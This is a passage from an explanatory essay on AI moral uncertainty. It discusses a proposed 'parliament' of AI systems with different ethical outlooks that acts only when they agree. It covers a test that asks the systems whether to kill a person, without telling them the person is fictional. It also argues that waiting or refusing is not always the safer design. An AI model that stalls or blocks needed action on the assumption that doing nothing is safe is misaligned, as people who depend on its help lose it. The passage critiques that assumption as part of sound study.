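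*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends that a system that recognizes a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on every view or wait while people deliberate further. Dale and Saad propose something similar, a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. One member might be a utilitarian, another might believe in strict moral duties, and a third might follow common sense. They suggest testing the parliament by asking it whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without telling the members that the person is fictional. If the rules require unanimity, a single vote against would prevent the killing.

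Members that share a blind spot, as Hugh's copies do, would be no safer together than one of them alone. Requiring unanimity also blocks more good actions. If each of three members independently approves 90% of good actions, together they will block about 27%.

The parliament is safer only if doing nothing is safer than making a mistake. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this isn't true in combat or on a motorway, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the similar example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other. It may not be true of the reservoir either. While the parliament waits for agreement, the water goes to whoever gets there first, and the nurse and the engineer might both think that less fair than either of their rules.
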